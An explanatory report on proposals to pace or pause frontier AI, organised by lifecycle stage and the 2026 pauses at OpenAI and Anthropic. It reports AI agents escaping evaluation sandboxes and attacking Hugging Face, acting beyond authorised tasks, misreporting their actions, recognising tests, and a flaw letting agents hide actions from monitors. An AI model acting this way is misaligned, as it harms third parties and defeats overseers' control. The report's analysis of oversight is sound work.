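# Proposals to pace or halt frontier AI, and whether they reach research, testing or commercial use

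## The stages of an AI system's life and what can be restricted at each

Proposals to pace or halt frontier AI would slow, suspend or forbid particular kinds of work on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Heads of AI companies, their employees, legislators and researchers put forward most of the current proposals in 2026. They use words such as "slow down" and "pause" for very different rules. One rule might keep a company from training its next model, another might allow the training but delay the sale, and a third might require a person to approve what a finished model does. It is easier to tell these rules apart after learning how a company makes a frontier model, who uses the model before the public does, and what the model can access at each stage.

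### From training data to a customer's office

Suppose a company is building a frontier model called Heron, starting with pretraining. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, developers and data workers first gather and clean a huge number of examples from across the internet. The company then runs these through a neural network for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, either its own or a computing provider's. Whenever the network makes a mistake, the training software adjusts the strengths of its internal connections, which engineers call weights. The result is a base model, in practice a very large file of weights.

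Heron has no tools during pretraining and cannot act on anything outside the training cluster. A restriction on pretraining would prevent the next large model from being built, and a government could apply it partly through the suppliers of chips and data centres. The company could still improve the models it already has. This matters more than it used to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from later training and from extra computation at the time of use.

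Much of that later training is reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts tasks, people or software score the attempts, and the training process makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Software can do the scoring wherever it can check an answer, as in mathematics and programming. To practise programming or computer security, Heron needs somewhere to run commands, so engineers give it a sandbox, which is an isolated set of machines with files, a terminal and perhaps a browser. From this stage on, Heron takes actions, and whether their effects stay inside the sandbox depends on how well it is isolated. A restriction on RL would keep the model's skills roughly where they are, while older models stayed on sale and pretraining of other models continued. The halt at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, that Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* applied to this stage.

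Testing happens at several stages. Developers alternate between training and testing until the results satisfy them, and METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, lists evaluations during training, before deployment and after deployment in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The testers may be the company's own staff or outsiders. To find out whether Heron could break into a computer network, they have to give it tools and a network to attack, which can make the test more dangerous than anything a customer will later do with the model. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents (models that use tools to carry out many steps toward a goal by themselves) got out of such a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A rule against testing would prevent such accidents but also remove the evidence that people need for most other decisions about the model. A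 narrower rule could govern test conditions, such as internet access.

Heron's first regular users are likely to be the company's own employees. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it, and distinguishes this from development, when the system exists but is not yet used for work. Employees often use versions without the refusals and filters that customers get. Such a version may read the company's private code, write to experimental code, start training runs and call on other AI systems. If a rule stopped employees from using it, engineers and researchers would lose a tool, but customers would not notice at first.

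Outsiders would have trouble noticing too. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues write that internal uses "currently face limited external oversight" (*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, 2026). The law also covers these uses unevenly. California's and New York's frontier AI laws address internal use, but Kwon and Casper point out that neither defines the key word "extensively". The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2025, could not be enforced against a system that never leaves the company.

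Next the company decides whether to sell Heron, and how. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists gradual release, gated access and hosted access among the options. With hosted access, the weights stay on the company's servers and customers send requests to those servers. A developer can also publish the weights, but nobody can recall them afterwards. A restriction at this stage keeps the public and paying customers from using the model. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, for instance, proposes giving government the power to stop or discourage a model's deployment where the danger of catastrophe is significant.

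Blocking the sale of a model leaves its weights in existence, and the company's employees can keep working with them. Anthropic put a first version of Claude Mythos into internal use on 24 February 2026 and had still not released it to the public four months later, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post on the blog AI Futures Notes. The post argues that delaying release alone widens the gap between what a company has and what society understands, so it recommends against delay unless development and internal deployment also slow down. It grants that delay probably reduces misuse by criminals in the short term, and its author is "far from confident" of the overall balance.

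Finally, customers use Heron. A person might type questions into a chat window, while a business might give the model access to its mail, customer records and payment system through scaffolding, the extra software that lets a model use tools and remember what it has done. A restriction at this stage applies to a particular use. For example, a hospital might let Heron summarise records but forbid it to change prescriptions. Developers also continue to fine-tune released products based on what users report, so a rule against training would have to specify whether it covers such updates.

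### Why internal deployment matters: recursive self-improvement

Employees can use Heron to build Heron's successor. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the use of AI models to build more capable successors, which then do the same. In "full" RSI, no human takes part. Some writers use the term more strictly than others. Scientific American defines it as the point at which AI systems can design and build their successors with little human input. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, uses it for AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, which he believes has already begun across the industry. But in late November 2026 he said that models could not yet build their successors without human intervention, though they might become able to "in the near future", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines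 plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

Heron writes code and designs experiments for the next model, which does that work better, so the one after it may arrive sooner. All of this can happen without a sale, a release or a customer. Kwon and Casper therefore describe internal deployment as upstream of external deployment, meaning that what a company does with its models in private this year shapes what it can sell next year, and when. OpenAI claims that its agents put in about three days of work for every day its human researchers work, as Luisa Rodriguez recounts on the 80,000 Hours podcast, though a day of agent work may not accomplish as much as a day of a researcher's. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help, according to The Straits Times.

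RSI also changes how far a company falls behind if it stops alone. Rodriguez reasons that if OpenAI paused for a month today, its rivals would gain about a month. A rival that had fully automated its research might do several months' worth of work in that time, which would widen the gap. She adds that nobody knows what would happen once AI did all the research.

### Advice and action

How much a person decides can vary even when Heron is at the same stage. In decision assistance, the model informs or recommends, and a person decides and acts. For example, Heron drafts an order to a supplier, and a clerk reads it and sends it. In autonomous deployment, the model takes actions with outside effects without a person approving each one, as when Heron places the order itself. Both uses may run on identical weights. They differ in the scaffolding and in the permissions someone has granted.

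This distinction applies across the stages. During an RL run or a test, Heron may take thousands of steps in its sandbox without anyone approving them, and if the sandbox has an unguarded path to the internet, those steps can reach other people's machines. Inside the company, Heron can suggest a code change for an engineer to review, or it can make the change and start a training run itself. A law that covered only autonomous products would not have applied to the attack on Hugging Face, which grew out of an evaluation.

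Human approval can also be a weak check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes early evidence that reliance on AI tools encourages "automation bias", a tendency to trust a system's output without enough scrutiny. A clerk who approves four hundred of Heron's orders in an hour formally makes each decision, but has an average of nine seconds to review it.

### Pacing, pause and ban

Pacing means slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. Amodei says it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". A pause stops a stated activity until a set date or until a condition is met, while a ban prohibits it with no set end.

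In practice, a pacing plan can include pauses. The Straits Times reported that by the end of November 2026 Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, pushed back the full internal deployment of a frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. Each measure restricts a different stage, so the word "pacing" alone doesn't specify what is being restricted. Outlook India reported in *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* that Elon Musk, who heads a rival AI company, endorsed Amodei's September call for capabilities to grow more slowly. Musk then added that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. On his reading, capabilities would keep growing as fast as before, but out of public view.

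Companies can stop training new models without withdrawing existing products. Running a finished model, which engineers call inference, requires its weights and enough chips, and both remain when the company stops work on a successor. Rodriguez notes that companies could stop building anything more powerful tomorrow and people could keep using ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini exactly as they do now. Anthropic's delay was a small example. The company released two new models on 9 November 2026, the same month that pretraining of its next one had been due to start. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, pointed out this timing as a criticism.

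### Four kinds of trigger

A restriction also needs a trigger. The simplest is a date, or a fixed number of days after some event. The 2023 open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, according to The Indian Express, and Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones. Dates are easy for everyone to check, but six months may be far too long for one safety problem and far too short for another.

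A compute threshold is measured in FLOP, the arithmetic operations used to train a model. According to AI Futures Notes, the European Union's AI Act treats models above 10^25 FLOP as posing "systemic risk" by default, and California's law sets its threshold for frontier models at 10^26. If 100,000 chips each sustained 10^15 useful operations a second, a round figure for illustration, they would together perform 10^20 operations a second. They would pass the European threshold after 10^5 seconds, a little over a day, and the Californian one after 10^6 seconds, just under twelve days.

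A company can work out how many operations a training run will take before it begins, so a compute rule can take effect before a dangerous model exists. But computation is only a rough stand-in for ability. Rodriguez gives the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which in early 2025 released a model that rivalled the best American ones and had reportedly needed a fraction of the computing power. A count of training operations also leaves out any ability a model gains by computing for longer on each answer.

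A capability threshold is a limit on what a model can do, and only testing can show whether the model has crossed it. OpenAI's safety framework, for example, has a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Such thresholds target the danger directly, provided that someone can measure it. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), objected to one proposed federal framework because recursive self-improvement, loss of control and even cyber and weapons-related capability lack agreed methods of evaluation. Rodriguez reports that in safety tests, OpenAI's Astra recognised around half the time that it was being tested, which makes its good behaviour weaker evidence of safety. Testing can also show that Heron has crossed a threshold only after Heron has been built and could be stolen.

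The remaining trigger is an unmet safety condition, under which work stops or may not start until the developer shows that a stated safeguard is in place. It is often combined with a capability threshold. METR found that company safety policies commonly include a commitment to halt development if worrying capabilities appear before the matching safeguards do. In August 2026 OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it validated its safeguards and gathered more evidence of alignment, meaning that the model behaves as its developers intend. The Tribune carried the company's statement in *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*. Such a condition is attractive because it lasts as long as the problem does, but it gives a great deal of power to whoever judges the evidence.

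### Questions for every case

Stage and trigger still leave much open. The author of Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for its delayed pretraining, that nobody outside will see the day it starts, and that the delay lasts until Anthropic declares itself satisfied. The 14-day wait exempts alignment, security and safety work, and the company itself draws the line between that work and research on capabilities. Someone who thinks both measures wise could still want answers on these points. The same seven questions apply to a company's promise, a bill in a legislature and a treaty:

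- Which activity does it restrict: pretraining, reinforcement learning, testing, internal deployment, commercial deployment, or autonomous action at any of these stages?
- Which systems does it cover, and does it reach models that already exist?
- What trigger brings it into force?
- What exceptions does it allow, for instance for safety research?
- Who decides that the trigger or an exception applies?
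- Who checks compliance, and what can they see?
- What ends it?

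## What AI companies stopped in 2026, and at which stage

The pauses that took effect in 2026 were ones AI companies imposed on their own work. OpenAI halted several kinds of training, testing and internal use between July and October, and it shelved a release. Anthropic stopped some of its tests and part of its reinforcement learning. Most of these decisions followed incidents in which agents reached other people's computers or websites. A pause at one stage does little to prevent accidents at another, so it helps to know at which stage the incidents happened.

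### Where the incidents happened

The July attack on Hugging Face began during OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations of several models with reduced safeguards. OpenAI attributes the attack mainly to a research model that it used only internally, comparable in scale to its commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol. The models communicated through channels they had no permission to use, got onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems. METR, which investigated the episode independently, counted about 1,200 agents, of which about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI's technical report, which Axios covered in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), describes models exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments weeks earlier, and the company failed to act on those warning signs.

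Anthropic and Meta have disclosed similar cases, in which their models entered real organisations' systems during evaluations, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Anthropic's disclosure at the end of July covered three organisations and misconfigured tests going back to April. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* also names Google among the companies with reports of misbehaving AI.

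A milder case at OpenAI involved a model that can work toward one goal for a very long time. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox. OpenAI says this one often kept trying, sometimes by looking for ways to act outside the sandbox. The company gives the example of an internal evaluation on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a significant improvement and posted to GitHub, a public site for sharing code.

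Other incidents happened during training. OpenAI confirmed that agents in training had used the websites of the US Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), according to Financial Express' *OpenAI pauses AI model training second time in 3 months*. Most of the activity that OpenAI flagged was routine collection of public information to answer questions, but one agent republished SEC information on an unrelated public page without being asked. The Associated Press reported in the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) that agents found developer keys for government data at the Department of Education, though they gathered only public information. Transluce, an AI evaluator, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack one of the department's websites. OpenAI has not confirmed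 this.

OpenAI also found at least 53 cases of an agent uploading an image from a ChatGPT user's activity to an image-hosting site under an unlisted link. The users had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data, but not to publish it. Their consent to training suggests that these uploads also happened during training.

An OpenAI model got into an Australian health system's database. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, calls the model "experimental", which suggests that it was in research or testing rather than on sale, but doesn't show which of the two.

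No published account traces any of these incidents to a product that a customer was using. This is partly because products carry more safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concludes from later tests that the safeguards on the company's products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI was assessing its own safeguards, but the finding is consistent with the reduced safeguards in the July evaluation. Monitoring was also uneven. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that until the summer, the company mainly monitored internal deployments and frontier RL runs, and did not cover every training run or every use of a model with tools.

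The companies themselves found and reported most of these cases, so the pattern is limited evidence. If an agent oversteps on a customer's network, the customer might be the first to record it, or nobody might. Still, a rule that only delayed the sale of new models would not have affected any of the cases whose stage is known.

### What OpenAI stopped in July and August

According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack took place on 11–13 July, and the company discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. OpenAI says it immediately paused frontier model runs in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools with a path to the internet. This first pause depended on what a model could reach, regardless of whether it was in training or under test. OpenAI restored a more limited way to execute code "fairly quickly", then reviewed its workloads one at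 a time to decide which could safely resume.

In the better-known but narrower pause, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Meanwhile, it strengthened its research environments, had teams attack those environments and extended its monitoring. The pause, as described, would not cover a research model that OpenAI never meant to sell, and a model of that kind was chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. It is not clear from OpenAI's announcement whether it kept training such models during the two weeks. Either way, the restrictions on code and internet access would have limited what those models could do.

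OpenAI announced this pause on 18 August without giving a start or end date. The announcement used the past tense, so the public seems to have learned of the pause after it was over. In September the company described it as a pause in "certain frontier training", followed by smaller-scale work under stricter controls.

The hold on OpenAI's largest planned RL run lasted longer, until 28 August. OpenAI also held back other large runs meant for future versions of its next model, Astra, while it set higher standards for the environments they would run in. On 1 September, OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

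Customers kept their service throughout. The technology site tbreak pointed out that the August pause covered training and not inference, so OpenAI's data centre region in the United Arab Emirates continued to serve existing models. This was true of inference for customers, but inside OpenAI's research clusters, inference with tools had been the first thing to stop. A law that banned or exempted "inference" without specifying whose would apply to both.

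The new controls also slow research a little even when nothing is paused, because monitoring requires extra computation. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all RL training and evaluations that involve tools, for models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and they pass anything worrying to larger automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that this takes roughly 20 per cent as much computation as the work being monitored.

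### Astra and the Preparedness Framework

OpenAI had a written policy for deciding when to hold work back. Its Preparedness Framework, first published in 2023, sorts dangerous abilities into levels. At "High", OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it deploys the model. At "Critical", it needs them during development as well. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions that OpenAI sets out:

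- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems, and build working ways to exploit them, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets from beginning to end, given only a broad goal.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, as the framework requires, and that this might be the first time a leading company had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks. OpenAI applied its strictest security rules to all work on Astra and all other cyber-related work. Some of Astra's training and testing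 already met these rules. A significant number of workloads stayed paused until engineers had moved them to more secure systems, with priority given to safety and alignment research.

On 1 September OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical rating, the first it had given any model and the one that requires the strictest treatment. In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and an operating system and combined them into working attacks. OpenAI also announced that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release. Its own staff had decided both the rating and whether the safeguards were sufficient.

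The evidence for the safeguards came largely from OpenAI's own tests. When testers tried to talk the models into forbidden cyber work, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Further filters supplement the model's own refusals. OpenAI also built a test modelled on the Hugging Face attack. It gave the models very hard tasks and planted tempting targets in the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went after those targets in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did.

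Outside testing was less reassuring. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reported that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations. Such attacks tamper with software that other people install. The two results do not contradict each other, since the scenarios differed. But a model that behaves safely in one scenario may not in another, and the company that wants to resume work usually chooses which scenarios to test.

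The summer's events also exposed a gap in the framework, which requires safeguards during development only at the Critical level. Astra, the first model OpenAI rated Critical, had no part in the Hugging Face attack. The model that did was not rated Critical, so the rule for development did not apply to it. OpenAI went further than its policy required and stopped RL and research inference for models below the Critical level. In August the company acknowledged that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework" and promised to revise the document. eWeek reported OpenAI's view that the text, written largely in December 2023, was out of date for models that can hack autonomously.

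By 18 November OpenAI was using a broader procedure, described in its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The procedure divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before the model moves from one stage to the next. This closes part of the gap, because OpenAI reviews a model before employees start using it, whatever the model's rating. OpenAI also wants something like a safety case before frontier reinforcement learning runs continue, as it set out in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

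Another clause of the framework lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. There is a sensible argument for applying this clause to releases, but the argument is much weaker for safeguards during development. If anyone can already buy the dangerous ability elsewhere, holding back one more model protects few people. A rival's release, however, does not make OpenAI's own sandbox more secure, and an agent that escapes from it does the same damage whatever rivals sell.

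### The September pause

On 20 September an OpenAI research model that was supposed to train offline got around the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and staff stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint. OpenAI says it contained the incident.

A month before this delay, OpenAI had published a standard for such cases. When its monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. If those teams cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The alert on 20 September came well within the time OpenAI allows for an alert. If it counted as critical, though, the stop came about two hours late, which is long enough for an agent to take many steps.

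OpenAI disclosed the incident on 25 September and announced a much broader halt. It had already stopped the affected run and would not resume training that model, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). It also paused all other training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Unlike the August pause, this one explicitly included testing. It also covered research models, whether or not OpenAI meant to sell them.

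News reports differed on what had stopped and why. The Los Angeles Times reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models, and tied the decision to the incidents on government websites, which the company had disclosed a few hours earlier. Mint and others tied it to the escape on 20 September. OpenAI's wording is ambiguous, because "with tool-use" might apply only to inference, or also to training and evaluation. If it applies to all three, pretraining could have continued, because it involves no tools.

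OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to "hit pause" again as new problems appeared. This is the loosest form of safety condition for resuming, because it doesn't specify the safeguards or who has to be confident.

OpenAI restarted RL training and internal inference of its frontier models on 1 October, as The Tribune reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The 11 days are counted from the incident on 20 September. The wider halt ended only six days after it was announced. OpenAI disclosed the restart on 23 October, so the public had no notice of it for about three weeks.

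OpenAI made substantial changes in that time and now trains frontier models without live internet access. Agents still practise with browsers and code, but in what Engadget describes as an "offline world" of stored web pages. This directly addresses accidents like the one on 20 September, and agents wandering through government websites. It may also have a drawback, because a model that learns to browse stored pages will first encounter the live web when employees or customers use it.

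OpenAI tested the new arrangement by having teams of its own AI agents try to break out of it. The agents found previously unknown flaws in software that OpenAI used and mistakes in how it had set up its own services, and used these to escape from sandboxes and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws before it resumed. It concluded that the exercise had not found a route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from the monitors. A route that takes more effort to exploit, or one that the test agents missed, could still exist.

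### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's other large decision in September, made on the 28th, was to shelve the commercial launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The model was to succeed the version of Astra that OpenAI had cleared for release at the start of September. The company had planned to build the new model into ChatGPT and its programming product, Codex.

The reasons mostly concerned how the model behaved, rather than dangerous abilities as such. In internal tests, GPT-6.1 Astra went beyond the tasks that users had authorised without checking back, used outside tools when doing so was unsafe, and did not always report accurately what it had or had not done. Rai reports that it showed more of what OpenAI called deceptive behaviour than its predecessor did. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the new model was less "lazy", meaning that it gave up less often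 on hard tasks, but that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. Persistence had also been linked to that risk in the long-horizon model, which kept going where its predecessors had stopped.

This stoppage applied only to commercial deployment, so OpenAI could keep training the model and using it in research. Jain said that OpenAI sets a particularly high bar when models go to users. That makes sense for protecting customers, but the year's known incidents happened where the bar was lower. GPT-6.1 Astra was not the model that escaped on 20 September, and withholding it from sale would not have prevented that escape.

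OpenAI gave no date for ending the hold and published no test for when it would end. In November it cited GPT-6.1 Astra as a case of holding a model back "when we need more time to meet our safety standards", which suggests it delayed the model rather than cancelled it.

### Anthropic's halts and its Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic said in a post on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and had paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. An RL environment is a set of tasks together with the files, tools and connections that the model may use on them. Anthropic chose what to stop by the kind of test or training task, so the same model could keep learning from safer tasks, whereas OpenAI had mostly chosen by model, pausing the latest or most capable ones.

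This approach suits incidents caused by misconfigured tests better, and it costs less. But it depends on the company knowing which environments are dangerous. That was difficult with the evaluations that reached real organisations, because Anthropic had not meant them to reach anyone.

Anthropic's written policy had moved in the opposite direction earlier in the year. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in effect since 24 February 2026, dropped a pledge to pause training powerful models if the company lacked adequate safeguards for them. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The reasoning, similar to that behind OpenAI's clause about rivals, is that a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. An advantage of the old pledge was that outsiders could tell whether Anthropic had broken it.

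Six months after giving up its promise to pause, Anthropic had paused some of its work, and OpenAI had stopped work on models when its framework did not require it to. Public incidents and the companies' own alarm explain what they did that summer better than their policies do. This may reassure people who think the companies take the risks seriously, but it makes their next response hard to predict, particularly if the next accident stays private or a rival is about to release something.

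### Who decided that work could resume

These episodes weaken a common objection to pauses, that a company could never stop in the middle of a race. OpenAI cut off research inference as soon as it understood what had happened in July, and it halted work on its best models within days of the September escape. Both times it kept its products on sale and later resumed work.

To stop a problem quickly, a company also has to notice it quickly. OpenAI took a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended to discover that its own agents were probably behind it. In September, better monitoring cut detection time to 15 minutes, and people caused the remaining delay.

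OpenAI and Anthropic also chose what to stop, for how long, and what evidence they would need to start again. Gina Neff, who directs a centre for technology and democracy at the University of Cambridge, called the August announcement "the case for safety by press release", according to tbreak, and asked whether voluntary safeguards work without government oversight. The analyst Zvi Mowshowitz was "very happy to see this", but said that details and follow-through mattered.

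Neff's criticism is partly unfair, because OpenAI did more than issue a press release. It rebuilt a research network, used a fifth more computation, published flaws that embarrassed it, and informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Her question about oversight still stands, because the public evidence for resuming came almost entirely from OpenAI. The company built the sandboxes, used its own models to attack them, and had its own staff judge the results.

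Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research (a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems), reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot earlier in 2026. They found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since repaired all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards. METR and Redwood said they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). They published their findings on 22 October, three weeks after training resumed.

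The November procedure still leaves the decision to OpenAI. The company says that its determinations "may be reviewed" with an internal safety advisory group and overseen by a committee of its foundation's board. Neither body is a regulator, and the wording does not require OpenAI to consult them. The ban on internet access during training will last until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget noted that OpenAI did not describe what those safeguards would look like.

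## The pacing plans of AI company leaders, July to September 2026

Each of the summer's pauses covered one company, which decided for itself when to resume. During the same months, employees and chief executives of the AI companies argued for an arrangement that would slow all the leading developers together. In July the employees asked for the means to do this, and by mid-September the heads of several companies agreed that progress should slow.

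### The employees' letter of July

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Their only request was that the US government support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the ability to slow down if necessary, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* also noted that the letter does not call for a stop or a pause.

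Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted the letter in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signatories note that the companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, after which capabilities could grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They argue that governments and companies might then want to buy time, but that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody has the technical or legal means to slow everyone at once. The signatories did not specify those means, which might include a way for one government to check how another country's companies use their computing power, or an agreed measure of how much AI research AI itself does.

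The word "automated" narrows the request mainly to the use of AI to build better AI, which happens largely in internal deployment. The request would not clearly apply if a company trained a larger model using only human researchers, or sold an existing model to more customers. The US government was already intervening at the point of release, and the employees wanted tools for the stage before that. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after officials examined what it could do.

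The letter had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*, and the programmer Simon Willison later counted 1,324. On the first evening, only about 10 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google's, according to a count based on LinkedIn's staff numbers. But the signatories included many of the people who direct the research, among them Amodei and four of his co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. According to Mowshowitz, Musk's xAI was the only company conspicuously missing.

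Not all the signatories thought it was time to slow down, or that it ever would be. Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, wrote that he did not know whether or when a deliberate slowdown might be necessary, but that it would be negligent not to have a plan for one. OpenAI endorsed the letter and put the need for pacing "at some point in the future". Anthropic stressed in its endorsement that tools for pacing would let society prepare. Neither company promised to slow down. Mowshowitz thought the letter masterfully worded because people could sign it without agreeing on how grave the danger was. But for the same reason, little can be inferred from the 1,300 signatures about how many signatories would support an actual slowdown.

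The day after the letter appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 4 September, in a letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to set up a joint pacing framework immediately and keep it until progress on safety had demonstrably overtaken the race for capabilities.

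### Amodei's essay of 12 September

Amodei went further than the letter he had signed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that the industry must improve its models more slowly, and he gave two reasons. One was that he believed AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing role in building the next generation of AI.

His other reason was the attack on Hugging Face. The damage was minor, but Amodei argued that a more capable group of agents, equally willing to ignore limits, could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This forecast assumes that capabilities keep growing quickly and that alignment does not improve. Amodei also did not treat the attack as one company's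 failure. Anthropic had had milder incidents, which he attributed partly to imperfect filtering of broken training environments, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026).

When the 2023 open letter called for a pause, Amodei thought it made little sense because nobody had a good answer for how to use the extra time. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. He wrote that studying alignment on them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models, however, misbehave in ways that researchers can examine. He believed that if slowing down gave researchers "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, and they used the time for alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk of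 something going seriously wrong.

The argument is plausible, but it would also support a stronger measure than the one Amodei proposed. If today's models can teach researchers so much, a company could stop training new ones for a year and study those it has. Amodei ruled this out, saying that "pacing does not mean halting model training". Olle Häggström, who thinks development must stop, compared the situation to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, and wrote that Amodei was proposing to slow to about 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) repeated the comparison and decided that 50 had been too generous. Whether Amodei's pace is slow enough depends on how close the danger is, which neither man claims to know, and on how quickly researchers can learn to detect it.

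Amodei's plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside assessors, such as METR, ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can verify its safety practices. Anthropic committed to this at once and asked governments to require it of other companies.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress.
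3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

Most of the slowing would happen in the second step. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, companies might agree on capability checkpoints, so that a model able to exploit software flaws at a certain rate would have to pass specified alignment checks before anyone developed or deployed it further. They could also limit the computation used in training, the structure of training runs, or the use of AI to improve AI. Unlike a checkpoint, which takes effect only when tests show danger, a limit on computation slows every model.

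For the third step, Amodei described four levels of possible agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*. The third level is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, which he compared to the SALT treaties that limited American and Soviet nuclear missiles. Infobae reported that he considered this limit only just possible.

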